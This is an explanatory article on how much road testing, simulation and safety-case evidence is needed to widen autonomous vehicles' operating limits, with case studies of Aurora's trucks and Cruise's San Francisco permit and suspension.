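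A small sample can also let a bad system pass. If a car averages one event per 1,000 miles in heavy rain, it has a 61% chance of completing 500 such miles without one.

These calculations are optimistic in two ways. If all 500 miles come from a single storm, they cover one kind of rain on a few streets, so they are weaker evidence than 500 miles from many storms. And if the company updates the software halfway through, only the second 12,500 miles test the version it will deploy, which doubles the overall bound to 2.4 per 10,000.

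The regulation also sets a number of miles but not how many events are allowed. One event in 25,000 miles raises the bound on the event rate to 1.9 per 10,000 miles. A company might restart the count after each event and present the first clean run. A car that has 1.2 events per 10,000 miles has a 5% chance of a clean run on each attempt, but a 40% chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts. The regulator should therefore ask for every mile of testing, including the runs that ended in an event.

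Mileage can't settle the question for the rarest and worst events. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, a company would need 300 million miles without a death. Thirty cars that together cover 2,400 miles a night would take about 340 years to drive that far.

Common events provide evidence sooner. CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) acknowledges that minor incidents and near misses may be early indicators of more serious ones. Suppose a car brakes hard twice per 1,000 miles on dry roads and four times in 500 miles of heavy rain. At the dry rate, the company would expect one hard stop in those 500 miles, and four or more would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. So 500 miles can be enough to show that rain is a problem, but it would take far more to show that rain isn't one.

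### What simulation and a safety case can add

California allows the updated safety case to use data from road tests or simulation, but simulated miles don't count towards the 25,000. Simulation is most useful for situations that are rare on the road. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car once every 5,000 miles in heavy rain, it would take 50 million miles of such driving to record 10,000 encounters. An engineer can simulate many variations of the encounter to find the speeds and rainfall at which the car fails to stop.

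The results depend on how realistic the simulated rain is. If spray from other vehicles hides a pedestrian until 30 m on a real road but only until 40 m in the simulator, all 10,000 runs share the error, and running another 10,000 doesn't reduce it. The company can check for this error by comparing detection distances in the recordings from its 500 real miles with those in a simulation of the same scenes.

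A safety case divides the claim "this car is safe in heavy rain" into parts that the company can test separately. Track tests might show that the car brakes at 3 m/s² on a very wet road and detects a child-sized dummy at 40 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the stopping formula gives a maximum speed of 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. The company could then ask the regulator to allow driving in heavy rain at up to 50 km/h, less any further margin, instead of asking it to remove the rain limit at every speed. Dozens of measured stops are much better evidence for this narrower request than 500 miles in which no pedestrian stepped into the road. The road miles are still useful because they can reveal hazards that the safety case left out.

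The operator can also widen a limit in stages. After the first 500 rainy miles, it might drive another 2,500 with specialists aboard. If no event occurs in the full 3,000 miles, the bound falls from 6 to 1 per 1,000 miles. A few driverless cars could then work in moderate rain before the whole fleet does. The operator should decide beforehand what would make it go back a stage, since it will be reluctant to withdraw a service that customers already use.

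### Aurora's trucks: daylight, night and rain

Aurora, which develops driving systems for trucks, began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025, at first only by day. Its three trucks had covered more than 20,000 driverless miles, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell, before Aurora (2025) added night driving on the same route in July. According to Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026), the first software release validated the Dallas–Houston route, the second night driving and the third runs to El Paso. Aurora (2026) said the fourth release, in February 2026, allowed its trucks to drive in rain, fog and heavy wind. By then they had covered 250,000 driverless miles without a collision that the company attributed to its system.

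| New condition | Driverless miles beforehand | Bound on attributed collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 20,000 | 1.5 per 10,000 miles |
| Rain, fog and heavy wind | 250,000 | 1.2 per 100,000 miles |

These totals provide little evidence about the conditions Aurora was adding. The first 20,000 miles came from a daytime service. Bad weather constrained the Texas operation about 40% of the time in 2025, so the 250,000 miles were driven disproportionately in good weather. The evidence for night and rain had to come mainly from other sources, such as supervised driving, track tests or simulation. To calculate a bound for rain, an outsider would need to know how many of the test miles were rainy and how hard it rained.

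Aurora ordered its first steps well. It added night driving on a route its trucks already used, so it could attribute any rise in hard braking to the dark. The fourth release added bad weather and supported expansion across the southern United States, which makes it harder to tell whether a new problem comes from the weather or from unfamiliar roads.

Aurora also had a strong commercial reason to widen its limits. Trucking Dive (2025) reported that the company expected night driving to more than double how much it could use each truck. If bad weather had stopped the trucks completely 40% of the time and the new release recovered all of that time, their available hours would rise by another two-thirds. The real gain is probably smaller, since "constrained" can include delays and the release doesn't cover every kind of weather. Gathering evidence takes capacity away from paid work. Early in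 2026 Aurora reduced its fleet, partly to free capacity for validating routes.

An observer still sat in the front of the trucks. The truck maker Paccar had asked for this in 2025 because the trucks contained prototype parts, although Aurora said the system drove without intervention. In May 2026, Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) still described driverless runs without an observer as a future step that would come with new hardware. The company launched that second-generation hardware in July, with new software on a new truck platform (Aurora (2026)). Evidence from the old trucks applies to the new ones only as far as they detect obstacles and brake at least as well, so the night and rain limits need another review.

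### Cruise: from night hours to all hours

Cruise's first paid driverless service ran only overnight on selected San Francisco streets. In December 2022 the company asked to cover the whole city at all hours and to raise its top speed from 30 to 35 mph. The California Public Utilities Commission approved the request on 10 August 2023 (CPUC, 2023).

The change was smaller than it sounds, because Cruise could already carry passengers without a driver anywhere in the city at any hour, as long as it didn't charge them. It could also charge for rides at any hour with a safety driver aboard. The company could therefore gain daytime experience before it sold daytime driverless rides.

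#### What the commission had before it

The CPUC mainly reviewed Cruise's updated passenger safety plan, which it found complete and reasonable. It was also encouraged by the company's record of five collisions under the driverless permit since June 2022, none with injuries.

The city's transport agencies had less favourable evidence. Between 29 May and 31 December 2022, emergency callers reported 92 unplanned stops by autonomous vehicles, most of them by Cruise cars. Cruise cars also obstructed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency, ran over a fire hose and entered an emergency scene. The city asked the commission to keep the service out of downtown and out of peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

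The commission found these incidents concerning but added no limits on hours, area or fleet size. Its rules set no performance threshold for approval, and the DMV had already approved operation at all hours. The commission described the city's reports as anecdotes that were not robust enough to change its conclusions.

The city also estimated that Cruise's cars had a much higher rate of injury collisions than human drivers, based on about 790,000 miles of driving. The CPUC rejected the comparison because the mileage was too small and the city hadn't adjusted for the type of road. It added that in three of the four collisions, another road user had hit the Cruise car from behind.

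The statistical objection is sound. Four collisions in 790,000 miles is about 5 per million, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13 per million. But such a small record couldn't show that the cars were safe either. Because the data couldn't settle the question, the outcome depended on who had to prove their case, and that burden fell on the city. Delaying approval for the downtown area or the rush hours would have been a reasonable way to limit exposure while better data came in.

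#### Whether the hours contributed to the suspension

Later that August, at around 10 p.m., an emergency vehicle hit a Cruise car that had entered a junction on a green light, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during an investigation, and the company agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV's statement, which Mission Local (2023) printed in full, gives no reason for the difference. A lower cap by day makes sense if a stalled car causes more trouble in heavy traffic, but the crash happened at night, when the higher cap gave less protection.

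On 2 October, at about 9:30 p.m., another vehicle hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market Streets and knocked the person into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph, according to the suspension order from California DMV (2023). The next day Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop and, according to the order, didn't tell them about the car's second movement. The DMV learned of it from another agency and received the longer video on 13 October.

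On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds, which concern unsafe vehicles, misrepresented safety information and unreasonable risk to the public, but not hours of operation.

The wider permit may still have contributed slightly and indirectly. Under the original permit, Cruise couldn't have sold a driverless ride at that place and time, because the service opened at 10 p.m. and excluded the downtown core. But it could have run the same car there without charging a fare. The street was also as dark at 9:30 as at 10:30, and the dangerous decision came after the car had stopped. At most, the extension put more cars on the road for more hours, which raised the chance that one of them would encounter a rare situation.

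Keeping the old hours would therefore have left the fault in place. Pulling over after a collision usually reduces danger because it clears the lane, but the software first needed to confirm that nobody was under the car. A company that asks to operate at new hours or on new streets should also test what its vehicles do after a crash, since the minimal risk manoeuvre can itself cause harm.

### Signs that a limit is wrong

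An operator doesn't have to wait for a serious accident to find out that a limit needs changing.

| Sign | Possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many stops just past the threshold | The margin is larger than necessary | Sensor error and response time |
| Incidents inside the envelope | The threshold is too loose, or the limit uses the wrong variable | Whether incidents become more frequent near the threshold |
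| Repeated overrides | A faulty sensor, an overly strict limit, or pressure to keep working | An independent measurement for each override |
| No stops at all | The hazard is rare, or the sensor is stuck | Public records of the hazard |
| New sensors, software or climate | The old evidence no longer applies | Which tests to repeat |

Suppose the driverless bus stops for fog 200 times in a year, and in 140 cases visibility never falls below 150 m. Lowering the 165 m trigger without other changes would prevent some of these stops but use up part of the safety margin. Extra stopping places reduce the margin the bus needs, and in the earlier example they brought the trigger down to 145 m. With them, the operator could avoid all 140 stops and keep the same protection.

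For incidents inside the envelope, the operator can sort them by distance from the limit. A delivery robot that must stop at 4 mm of rain an hour might have these incident rates:

| Rainfall | Incidents per 1,000 hours, robot A | Incidents per 1,000 hours, robot B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 mm an hour | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 2 mm an hour | 1 | 3 |
| 2 to 3 mm an hour | 3 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 mm an hour | 8 | 3 |

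Robot A's rain limit is probably too loose, and lowering it to 2 mm would remove the worst hours. For robot B, a stricter rain limit would reduce service without making the remaining hours safer. Its operator should look for another variable, such as darkness or crowding.

Overrides need a similar check. If a dispatcher bypasses a wind limit 30 times in a month and a nearby weather station shows acceptable wind in 28 of those cases, the vehicle's sensor probably reads too high. If the station instead shows excessive wind in 28 of them, the staff are ignoring a danger, and raising the limit to match their habits would increase it.

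A changing climate can make a calendar limit out of date, as happened to the seasonal speed zones when right whales moved to new feeding grounds. If ice now often forms on the delivery robot's riverside path in the last week of November, a closure from 1 December starts too late. If ice now arrives only in January, the same closure wastes a month of service.

The operator also has to judge whether a revised limit has worked. Suppose a fleet averages four incidents a month and the operator tightens a limit after a month with nine. The next month will probably have fewer than nine even if the new limit does nothing, because nine was unusually high. Comparing the results with the previous year's average is fairer than comparing them with the worst month. If it is safe, the operator can also tighten the limit on half of the routes first and compare the two halves over the same months.
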